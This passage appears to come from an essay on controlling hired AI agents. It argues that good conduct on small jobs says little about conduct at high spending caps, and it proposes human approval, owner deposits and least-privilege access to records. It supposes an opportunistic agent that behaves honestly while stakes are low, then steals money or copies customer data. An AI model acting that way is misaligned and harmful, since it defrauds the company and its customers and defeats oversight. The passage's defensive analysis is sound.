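A company can reasonably raise the cap after a run of good work if the early jobs mainly test competence, since an agent that makes careless mistakes will probably make some on small jobs too. But good conduct at $2,000 is weak evidence about conduct at $30,000, where the opportunist would gain more from stealing than from staying honest. A company that raises the cap that far needs some other protection, such as a person's approval for large payments or a deposit from the agent's owner.

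Spending limits also don't protect information. An agent that can read the company's customer records can copy them without spending money, and the company cannot take the copies back. The company can limit the loss by giving the agent only the records needed for each bill. If the job requires the whole database, the company can't limit the loss this way and must either find better evidence about the agent or keep the job in-house.
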